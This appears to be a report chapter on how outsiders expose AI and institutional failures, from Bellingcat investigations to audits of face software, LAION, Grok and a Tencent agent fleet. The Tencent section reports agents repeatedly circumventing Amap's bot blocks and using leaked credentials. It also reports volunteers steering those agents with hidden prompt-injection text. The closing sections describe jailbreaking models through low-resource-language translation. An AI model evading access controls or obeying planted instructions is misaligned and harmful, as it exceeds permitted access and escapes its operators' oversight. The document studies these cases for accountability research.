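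The later trial suggests that this caution was justified. In the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges criticised prosecutors for showing photographs of the accused at a press conference and, more severely, for putting evidence online before the verdict. They found that neither mistake had made the trial unfair. Bellingcat was not prosecuting anyone, but the public version of its *MH17* (2016) changed the names of the brigade's soldiers and blurred their faces. The group gave the JIT an uncensored copy.

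In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague sentenced three men to life imprisonment for causing the crash and murdering those on board, and acquitted a fourth. According to its press release, the court had "no doubt whatsoever" that a Buk missile fired from a field in separatist territory had hit the plane (District Court of The Hague, 2022). The defence objected that much of the evidence came through Ukraine's security service, but the judges replied that prosecutors had been open about this and had checked the material.

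The Russian armed forces are the closest counterpart in this case to an AI developer that withholds a failure. If the Joint Investigation Team (JIT) is right about the brigade, somebody in the Russian army knew that one of its launchers had gone to Ukraine. The JIT asked Russia for all relevant information in October 2014, but by May 2018 the Russian authorities had still not told it about the launcher. The Russian defence ministry contested the findings at a press conference in September 2018, and the JIT restated them in *Reaction JIT to press conference of Russian Ministry of Defense* (2018).

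### The Salisbury suspects

According to British prosecutors, two men poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The prosecutors charged them that September under the names on their passports, Ruslan Boshirov and Alexander Petrov. Later that month, Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspect Boshirov Identified as GRU Colonel Anatoliy Chepiga* (2018) reported that Boshirov was a decorated officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Bellingcat's *Second Skripal Poisoning Suspect Identified as Dr. Alexander Mishkin* (2018) identified Petrov 12 days later. Bellingcat worked on both investigations with The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

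The investigators needed more than photographs and maps to find these names. They used leaked Russian files, including passport records with old photographs, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. Chepiga's file contained a 2003 picture that "strongly resembled" a younger Boshirov, in words quoted by The Daily Beast's *One of the Skripal Suspects Identified as Russian GRU Colonel*. The files also helped them reconstruct his career. Meduza's *GRU colonel, Hero of Russia, Chechen War vet* (2018) gives Chepiga's date of birth and the region he came from.

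Some claims in the Chepiga report had stronger support than others. A resemblance between two photographs is fairly weak evidence alone and becomes persuasive only when the other evidence fits. Bellingcat also suggested that Chepiga had probably earned the title Hero of Russia, the country's highest award, in eastern Ukraine, because the award was secret and dated from 2014, when Bellingcat believed Russia was fighting secretly nowhere else. This is a reasonable guess, but the identification does not depend on it.

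The British authorities may have learned nothing from Bellingcat's findings. DW's *Bellingcat identifies Skripal poisoning suspect* (2018) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources close to the investigation, that the government already knew both suspects' real identities. If those sources were right, Bellingcat's contribution was to inform the public. *Bellingcat names second Skripal poisoning suspect as Russian GRU agent* (2018) notes that Russia denied any involvement in the poisoning.

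A government or police force can have good reasons for this kind of silence, such as protecting a source or a future trial. An AI developer usually has weaker reasons to keep quiet about its own system, because it is also protecting its reputation. It may still need to delay some details, as Citizen Lab did when it waited for Apple's fix before publishing and then gave only limited technical information.

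### Mistakes, leaked records and failed searches

Bellingcat's work on MH17 also shows how a good method can seem more precise than it is. In 2014 the team could not read the middle digit of the missile launcher's number, according to the Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat on MH17*. The team later decided that the digit was a 3, and a Bellingcat summary published by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, calls Buk 332 the only credible candidate.

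But the 2014 report had already included a launcher numbered 332. The team had compared the dents in a 2010 photograph of it with those on the Donetsk launcher, and had picked 3x2 as the closest match without suggesting that 332 and 3x2 might be the same vehicle. If they were, the team had failed to recognise it from the dents. The most likely reason is that a launcher collects new dents over four years, though the old photograph may have shown a different vehicle with the same number. The main identification holds either way, because the convoy videos were less than four weeks older than the Donetsk photograph. But dent patterns change with new damage, so they are less reliable than the word "fingerprint" suggests.

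The report was more careful about a second vehicle from the June convoy, a missile loader. It located the loader about 20 kilometres from the Ukrainian border on 20 July, but said it could not establish whether the loader had supported the launcher.

Leaked or bought records are harder for readers to check. Anyone with an internet connection can repeat most of the work on the missile launcher, but few readers can compare a leaked passport file with the original. They have to trust that the investigators obtained a genuine copy and that nobody altered it or selected which records to release. In the Skripal case, two organisations worked on the files together, which added a safeguard, but as partners they were not independent checks on each other.

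It is hard to measure how often such searches fail, because investigators seldom write up the ones that find nothing. These four cases are famous because they succeeded, so they show that small groups can make such discoveries, but not how often a search succeeds. Citizen Lab's own record includes a partial failure. In 2020 it found that NSO was using an earlier iMessage exploit, KISMET, but as far as it knows, nobody has publicly identified the flaw behind it. The researchers suspect that Apple's new defences happened to block the exploit.

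### Which of these methods work on AI agents?

The method of studying public traces carries over well to AI. Soldiers posted pictures of their convoy and security procedures without expecting strangers to study them, and OpenAI's agents left thousands of edits on a wiki that kept its history. In both cases, the evidence survived because a website was public by default.

Specialist vocabulary may help investigators trace AI agents even more than it helped Postma. Few people outside an air base would write "WS3" and "vault" on the same page, and the agents' obscure questions about Iowa's cancer rates were similarly distinctive. An agent that invents its own jargon would be even easier to trace once someone had seen the first example.

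Patience matters too, particularly in keeping old data. Citizen Lab found its exploit in a backup it had held for months, after learning what to look for from crashes on another phone. The traces of agents on urlquery.net had been public since at least March 2026, but the Transluce team understood them much better after learning from the wiki how the agents behaved. Citizen Lab also relied on help from activists, and AI investigators could similarly ask the owners of affected websites for private visitor logs.

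Attribution is harder with AI. A missile launcher picks up dents and stray paint that distinguish it from others of the same type, but copies of an AI model start out identical, and anyone can imitate their names and phrases once these are public. A partial remedy, suggested by Citizen Lab's unpublished process name, is to hold back one distinctive detail and check later finds against it, though this leaves other people with less to search with.

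These methods work only on behaviour that leaves a trace outside the developer. Bystanders could film the Russian convoy because it used public roads, but nobody could have found the agents' messages on OpenAI's internal package server by searching the web.

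## Which earlier AI failures did outsiders expose, and by what methods?

OpenAI's agents happened to leave traces on public websites. Most AI failures leave no such traces, but outsiders can look for these failures in other ways, such as by testing a product on sale or asking a public body for its model. Six cases between 2018 and 2026 each show a different method.

### A new test set for face analysis

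In 2017 several companies sold software that classified people in photographs as male or female. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, tried four demonstrations of such software on her profile picture. Two did not detect a face and the other two got her gender wrong, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. Because one photograph proves little, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru designed a larger test.

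The existing test sets were not much help. In one released by the US government, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on these women and still get a high score. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their websites offered photographs that researchers could use freely. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

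The two researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The overall error rates were 6.3%, 12.1% and 10.0%, respectively, which a company might have presented as good enough for sale. But the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.7% and 34.5%, while random guessing would give 50%. No product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time on lighter-skinned men.

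The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed a wide range of skin types. The pattern was much the same, and Microsoft's product misclassified only darker-skinned women in this group. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't establish the real one. The researchers thought skin colour itself might not be the cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data.

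The paper lists Gebru as an employee of Microsoft Research, so the team was not fully independent of Microsoft, whose product did best. However, the researchers used only the access any customer had and described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

None of the three companies had documented how well its product did on any public test of gender classification. They had probably missed the failure, despite earlier warnings. NIST, a US standards agency, had reported in 2015 that this kind of software did worse on women. When Buolamwini sent the companies the results in December 2017, Face++ did not reply for at least six weeks. IBM replied that it had been working for nine months on a new version with different training data, but did not say whether it had known about the gap.

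All three companies released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018 a follow-up audit ran the same portraits through them and compared the error rates for the best and worst groups. The gap had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women from its own version of the test, but the auditors found 17%. They discovered that IBM had counted only the cases where its software was at least 99% confident.

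The follow-up also covered two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's product was wrong on 31.4% of darker-skinned women and the product from Kairos, a smaller company, on 22.5%, while neither was wrong on any lighter-skinned men. Companies may well improve only if someone names them, but these results can't confirm it, because nobody had tested the two products in 2017 and we don't know how much they had improved since.

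The gains were also narrow. NIST later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. On the original task, *Saving Face* (2020) found notably larger gaps at Clarifai than at its competitors. No one had publicly audited Clarifai on that task before.

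In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to American police. These decisions followed mass protests over racial equality, so they can be credited only partly to the audits.

The test has since become harder to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group, no longer gives out the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The group has released the products' original outputs instead.

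### Known images in a training set

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images, with their captions, which the German nonprofit LAION published for training AI models. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators. In 2023 someone told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since closed, that the list seemed to include problematic material and that nobody would act on it. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, began investigating that September.

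American law forbids searching for images of child sexual abuse, so Thiel's investigation relied on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that works like a fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service can fetch an image from a web address and compare its hash with these lists, so the researcher never has to download or see the image.

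The first sample, based on the tip, produced no matches. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel describes next checking the entries most likely to be illegal, partly by using LAION's own ratings of how unsafe each image was. When PhotoDNA found a match, Thiel sent the address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could rule out false matches. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for entries that resembled the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. Because hashes can find only images already catalogued, Thiel also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for uncatalogued ones.

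Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* in December 2023. The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported.

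The 32 million entries were less than 1% of the dataset, but we can't estimate the total by scaling up the result, because Thiel had picked the most suspicious ones. However, about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and a developer who downloaded the images earlier could have received more of them. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images before it released the dataset, mostly by having a model compare each picture with a set of keywords. Thiel considered some of these keywords poorly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to recognise. Earlier in 2023, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had told Bloomberg that he knew of no abuse images in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data in great depth.

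As early as 2021, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats whether the dataset might contain abuse images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April. This was therefore a failure to interpret warning signs correctly. Thiel thought that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while compiling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. In March 2023 LAION calculated hashes for its images to prevent tampering with the dataset, but it did not compare them with the child-protection lists until 2024.

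LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) described this as a temporary step "in an abundance of caution". It later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint seems reasonable, since earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner. But Stanford had reported the addresses to child-protection organisations, which could get the images themselves removed, and the person who first raised the alarm had done so without result.

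LAION released the cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024. It had compared the dataset's hashes with 16.2 million from child-protection organisations, as well as others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). Thiel had warned that a public record of the deletions could work as a directory of abuse images. To avoid this, LAION also deleted tens of millions of other entries, so that comparing the old and new versions does not reveal which links were illegal.

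LAION went too far in calling 2,236 a strict upper bound and saying it refuted claims of many thousands. The number covers only images that the partner organisations already knew about, and LAION looked for exact matches, which miss any file that has been altered even slightly. LAION was probably right, though, that many of the 2,236 links were dead.

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models that developers have already trained on it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had released, from Hugging Face. By then people had probably built thousands of other models on it.

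Thiel could investigate this only because LAION had published its data. Most large AI companies keep their training data secret. Thiel suspected that their models had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not check.

### Asking a city for its algorithm

From 2018, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients on how likely they were to commit fraud. The model used hundreds of details about each person, such as their relationships, languages and mental health history. Each year the city investigated hundreds of people because of their scores. Outside investigators could not test this model the way Buolamwini and Gebru had tested face software, because the city did not sell it and recipients did not know how it worked.

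Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom, working with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, first obtained the algorithm's source code and technical documents through freedom-of-information laws. But source code only sets out how to build and run a model. The journalists also needed the model file, which holds what the model has learned, to calculate real scores, and the training data to know what the people in it were like.

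The journalists spent two years trying to get all three for a welfare model somewhere in Europe. Lighthouse Reports (2023) counts more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, with appeals in almost all of them and fees in some. Only Rotterdam handed over a model file, after a year of negotiation. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), they got the training data only because officials had included it without realising.

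The team then rebuilt the system. With a working copy, an investigator can change one detail about a person, such as gender, and see what happens to the score. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) note that the journalists could make their tests realistic because they had anonymised data on Rotterdam's residents. In March 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED reported that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The Pulitzer Center describes how the reporters also spent months in the affected communities, since they couldn't learn from a model's scores what an investigation does to someone's life.

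Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city had everything it needed to measure this discrimination. It had already stopped using the model in 2021, before the investigation, because its own Court of Audit warned that the model could produce biased results. The journalists then measured the bias that the Court had warned about in general terms.

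A drawback of this method is that the most open authority gets the most criticism. Dozens of other cities refused or delayed, and so avoided the scrutiny that Rotterdam received. Lighthouse did not choose Rotterdam for any special novelty in its system. If officials conclude that refusing is safer, the next investigation will be harder.

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a welfare-fraud model that treated people fairly, and it opened this work to Lighthouse and its partners, who published their analysis in 2025. The city tested the model for bias and adjusted it before piloting it on real applications. In the pilot, the model was still biased, though against different groups, and the city abandoned it.

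Amsterdam already knew about the failure that the investigation described. The investigation was useful because other governments rarely hear about attempts that go wrong despite considerable care, and they could learn from this one. Lighthouse Reports has investigated such systems in five European countries, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

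### Searching for shared conversations

In 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation through a link could also choose to make it discoverable by search engines. That summer, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations on Google, through a search that anyone could have done in a few minutes. According to Red Hot Cyber's *ChatGPT chats shared on Google!* (2025), the magazine searched with "Google dorks", which are commands that narrow the results, for example to addresses on a single website.

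In *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, Cox (2025) reported that a researcher had downloaded almost 100,000 of these conversations. They included what seemed to be confidential contracts and people's questions about their relationships, along with many harmless requests for writing help. Some users presumably wanted other people to find their conversations, so it is hard to say how many were leaks.

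OpenAI withdrew the option, which it called a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). It also marked the shared pages for search engines to ignore and asked Google to remove the existing results, and tens of thousands of links disappeared.

According to the marketing blog Growtika, the Dutch online investigator Henk van Ess and another researcher then found that more than 100,000 of the conversations were still in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. This was arguably more useful than another count of the Google results, because users who had heard that OpenAI had fixed the problem might have assumed that their conversations were private again.

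Fortune (2025) reports that users had to opt in and that a disclaimer warned them their chats could appear in search results. OpenAI could therefore argue that the feature worked as designed, but the disclaimer also shows that OpenAI knew what could happen. It apparently misjudged how many people would tick the box without understanding the consequences, so "misread" is the closest of the three labels.

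Later in August, Fortune found conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on Google too. Some of these also exposed failures of the model. In one, Grok explained how to make an illegal drug, and in another it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk, although xAI's terms forbid such uses. Normally only the developer can read ordinary users' conversations with a chatbot. An accidental leak lets outsiders read some of them, but they can't tell how typical these are, and studying them means reading things that people may have believed were private.

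### Counting Grok's images

Grok also has an account on the social network X, where it replies in public to users who mention it. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. The abuse was public, since the pictures appeared under people's posts and Grok's account acknowledged it. But xAI had not said how many such images there were, and several outside groups tried to find out.

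AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, was among the first to investigate the images Grok was posting. On 2 January 2026, its researcher Paul Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted over the previous eight days and used a Google AI model to label them. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

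Bouchaud also examined 100 images by hand to check the main percentages. A check of that size can easily be out by 10 percentage points, so it would reveal a labelling model that was badly wrong but not one that was slightly biased. Bouchaud was careful not to generalise beyond the sample, and reported that at least a quarter of another 50,000 posts, all mentioning Grok, asked for an image. But a later policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), described all 50,000 as requests for images.

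The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made over 11 days, starting on 29 December. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that time and, with help from AI, classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share suggests a total of about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also gives CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, reached by the same method.

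The estimate of 3 million is more reliable than the estimate for children. In a random sample of this size, chance is unlikely to shift the 3 million by more than about 30,000. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. Labelling errors could affect both estimates more than chance does, particularly because it is often hard to judge a person's age from a picture. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented, so its total could include images that people had requested of themselves.

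The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a lower estimate. Its reporters counted 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted images of men and children, and its period was two days longer, which probably explains much of the difference. More importantly, sexualised images made up a large share of Grok's output in both estimates.

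Another group, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected 1,625 requests for abusive images on 7 January. CIR's *Grok’d* reports that 72% of them concerned images of women. The sample indicates who the targets were, but not how common abuse was, because CIR had selected abusive requests.

X tightened its restrictions in January, limiting image generation to paying users and banning edits that put real people in revealing clothes. As with the face software, a second measurement was needed to tell whether the fix had worked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the figure on X had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The fix was only partial, since Grok's own website and app would still make far more explicit images. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who seemed to be minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

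Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X that month. Ofcom acted before CCDH published its estimate of 3 million, so that figure cannot have prompted Ofcom's investigation. Such estimates may matter more later, when regulators and lawmakers decide how serious the harm was. The New York Times article, for instance, is in the US House Judiciary Committee's records for February.

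xAI was in a much better position to count the images, as it had all of them along with the requests. Either it never counted, which would make the scale of the problem a misread failure, or it counted and kept the answer to itself. Outsiders cannot tell which from the images alone.

The table below sets out the access that each investigation needed and the kind of failure it exposed.

| Case | Method | Access needed | Unseen, misread or withheld? |
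|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2018 | Building a balanced test set | The same as any customer | Probably unseen, despite earlier warnings about women's faces |
| LAION-5B, 2023 | Matching hashes of known images | A public dataset, plus help from child-protection organisations | Misread |
| Rotterdam, 2023 | Records requests, then rebuilding the model | Code, model file and training data | Unseen, because the city never tested for it |
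| Amsterdam, 2025 | Analysing a model with the city's cooperation | The city's own work on the model | None of these, as the city was looking for bias itself |
| ChatGPT conversations, 2025 | Search engines and web archives | Public web pages | Misread |
| Grok images, 2026 | Sampling and labelling public output | Public posts on X | The abuse was public; its scale was misread or withheld |

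## How much do language skills matter?

An outside investigator who knows a foreign language can read local sources, such as newspapers and official records, and understand the politics around them. Bellingcat, for instance, identified the Salisbury suspects by working with a Russian outlet and using leaked Russian files. Language skills also let an investigator question an AI system in languages its developer tests less, where its answers or safeguards may be worse. So far, there is stronger evidence that language skills help with this kind of testing than with tracking down rogue agents.

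Knowledge of German played no part in finding the German wiki, though the case may look like a counterexample. The researchers searched using guesses about old wiki software, and the agents' messages they quoted were in English. The helper they thanked for translation may have made the site easier to understand after they found it.

### The agents on Tencent's cloud

A month later, volunteers found AI agents working on a task entirely about China. On 3 October 2026 several members of the Swarmchasers group joined a hackathon on AI swarms to build tools for analysing incidents like the Hugging Face attack. FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) says AI Digest and Grove Research organised the hackathon. One of the Swarmchasers members already had software for studying the public records of urlquery.net, the web-scanning service where Transluce had found earlier agent activity.

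When the team counted which websites people and programs were asking urlquery.net to scan, Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba, unexpectedly came top for 4 October. The discovery was pure luck, according to *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体).

The agents were trying to answer questions such as which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most Amap users navigate to, and what share of users choose it. Amap blocks automated visitors, and the agents kept looking for ways around the block. The volunteers published their first findings that day, while the agents were still running, and a full report on 14 October. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), the full report, counted more than 2,600 attempts to extract data between 28 September and 8 October. It called the agents a "fleet" because the volunteers found no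 evidence that these agents were coordinating, whereas those on the German wiki had.

Other reports give different totals. *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives 2,818 attempts. *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (岳, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily, gives at least 35,300 network requests, a different measure because one attempt can trigger many requests. Very few attempts succeeded. TMTPost's article reports that five runs obtained the entrance figures.

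### Whose agents were they?

The agents had their results sent to temporary online inboxes, some of which the volunteers could read. By 5 October the volunteers had inspected 17, all created by Tencent Cloud servers. An earlier count was 14 out of 15, so one inbox may have had a different origin. The Tencent link, like the Azure addresses on the German wiki, is only weak evidence of who was responsible.

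The agents' requests also passed through an intermediary server named "hysandbox-ats". In August, Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses ending in "hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com", and "HY" is the brand prefix of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to have a sandbox with that name. The dates in the agents' labels also fitted China's time zone, which several other countries share.

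This evidence was enough to identify the owner of the sandbox but not the model running inside it. The volunteers' preliminary report, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), went slightly too far when it described the agents as "likely from Tencent Hy", meaning the Hunyuan unit. The full report said only that the sandbox was consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure.

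The volunteers concluded that the agents were almost certainly not Claude, although some called themselves Claude and 211 of the scan records carried a "claude" label. The style of the agents' code was closer to that of Tencent's Hy4 and of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

### What did reading Chinese add?

The discovery and the attribution required almost no Chinese. Someone who knows only English can read a list of the most scanned websites, a server's address and a certificate as easily as a Chinese speaker can.

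Chinese was more useful for working out what the agents were doing and why. TMTPost's article makes a good case that Tencent's agents were trying to get past Alibaba's defences as part of a test. Each question had one exact answer, which a model could find on Amap but was unlikely to have memorised. Without those details, a reader might reasonably suspect commercial spying, because Tencent and Alibaba are competitors and both are building AI assistants that help people find local services. But the agents looked up only 216 places, one per run, and some of their programs accepted pages that were a month old, so the data would be worth very little to a competitor.

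The same article reports the volunteers' guess that the questions came from Hy-LifeSearch, an internal test that Tencent lists in its documentation for Hy4. The guess is hard to check because Tencent has not published the test's contents.

Language also affected who would talk. The volunteers published a Chinese version of their report, and the next day a source confirmed to National Business Daily that there was a Tencent connection. Tencent made its first public statement a day later. A foreign group with a good translation program would still have needed the trust of someone at the company.

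### The volunteers talk to the agents

After the preliminary report appeared, the volunteers noticed a comment in one of the agents' inboxes that used "fleet", their name for the group of agents. It seemed likely that the agents were reading about themselves, but the volunteers could not be sure who had written the comment, because an unknown third party had already left a note in one of the inboxes citing the report and advising the operator to change its infrastructure.

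The volunteers then added text to the report's web page that people could not see but an agent fetching the page would read. The text advertised a service that could obtain data for agents. The volunteers ran this service themselves, with help from a Claude agent. The service received about ten requests. Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time an outside party had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents.

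The published exchange is in Chinese. On 7 October the volunteers asked an agent which model it was and whether it was in contact with others. It replied that it was an automated research agent and that its operator was checking a public figure on a map. When they asked about its computing environment, it said it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct internet connection, declined to give more details for security reasons, and thanked them for their help. Another agent insisted that it was a single session and not part of the fleet they were investigating.

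These answers are weaker evidence than they may seem. The agents had learned of the service from a page that already named both Tencent and the sandbox, so they could have been repeating what they had read. They also disagreed about whether they were taking a test. The conversations are better evidence of how the agents behaved than of who was running them.

The volunteers had used a prompt injection, text planted to steer any AI system that reads it. A criminal could plant similar text to get passwords out of an agent. The volunteers took some precautions, such as asking the agent to remove keys, passwords and other secrets from its replies. *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the volunteers later admitted the deception and closed the service. They also urged operators to limit such agents' internet access and supervise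 them.

Other investigators have good reasons to be cautious about copying this. The volunteers' answers helped some agents finish a task they were pursuing by improper means, and may have spoiled the operator's test. Contact also contaminates the evidence, because anything an agent writes afterwards may reflect what investigators told it. It would be sensible to save a complete record before making contact, and to tell the operator first if its identity is reasonably clear. The volunteers did not notify Tencent before publishing their preliminary report.

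### Tencent's response

Before publishing the full report, the volunteers sent Tencent a list of questions but received no formal answer. They did hear from a person close to the company, whose account appears in 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026). This person said the activity came from a temporary project, now finished, in which an evaluation team separate from Hunyuan's developers was testing other companies' models.

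On 16 October Tencent's Hunyuan unit confirmed that the agents were evaluating third-party models and had browsed the web in ways the company did not intend. It denied that Hunyuan models were involved and said a review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring. Reuters said this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged rogue actions by its agents. Alibaba declined to comment.

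This settled which company was responsible, but outsiders still cannot check which models it was testing. The resemblance to GLM fits Tencent's account better than the resemblance to Hy4 does. National Business Daily's source had also claimed that the agents did nothing abnormal, which is hard to accept because at least one of them had obtained data with access credentials that another company had accidentally leaked. But the volunteers found no evidence that the agents had broken out of Tencent's sandbox or defeated Amap's main defences.

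It is unclear whether Tencent missed this failure, misread it, or knew about it and did not disclose it. The agents kept running for about four days after the preliminary report, but Tencent has not said when it first learned of the problem.

### Asking the same questions in other languages

The case for language skills is stronger when investigators test what a chatbot tells the public. In an early example, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about candidates, polls and voting before the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates.

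Bing's error rate was 37% in German, 24% in French and 20% in English. It also did not answer 59% of the questions in French, against 39% in English and 35% in German. A chatbot cannot make a factual mistake on a question it doesn't answer, so Bing's French may look better than it was. Comparisons between languages should report both figures.

The largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came two years later. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, recruited 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters put a common set of news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and added some of their own. Journalists then marked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and how well they separated fact from opinion.

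They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The broadcasters found these problems across languages and countries, so the failures were not confined to small languages. But the study is not well suited to ranking languages, because different journalists marked the answers in each country and some may have been stricter than others. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have replaced the models several times since, so the percentages may not hold for today's products.

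In an exercise led by Singapore, members of the international network of government AI institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used ten languages, ranging from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and tried to get round the models' restrictions. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes safeguards whose strength varied with both the language and the kind of harm.

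This design isolates the effect of language better than the news study does, because the testers gave the same models translations of the same prompts. They tested only two models, though, and developers of larger commercial systems may do more multilingual testing.

Local knowledge can matter even when a model's grasp of the language is good. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a Norwegian test of how nine models handled conspiracy theories about the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which 77 people died. The models mostly got the facts right and refused openly malicious requests. But after rejecting the violence, they sometimes made the ideology behind it sound respectable. Some models refused to write extremist slogans but produced them when asked for a translation. An automatic fact-check would probably have passed many of these answers,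 and it took people who knew how Norwegians argue about the attacks to see what was wrong with them.

### Can machine translation replace a speaker?

Small groups would benefit if translation software could replace human speakers, since it is cheap and covers far more languages than any team could. In the Tencent case, the agents' questions were short and factual, and a language model could translate them well enough for an English speaker to follow.

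Investigators can even use translation software to find serious failures in languages they don't speak. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of these languages, while the same requests in English almost never worked. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows that this method can reveal gaps in a system's safeguards.

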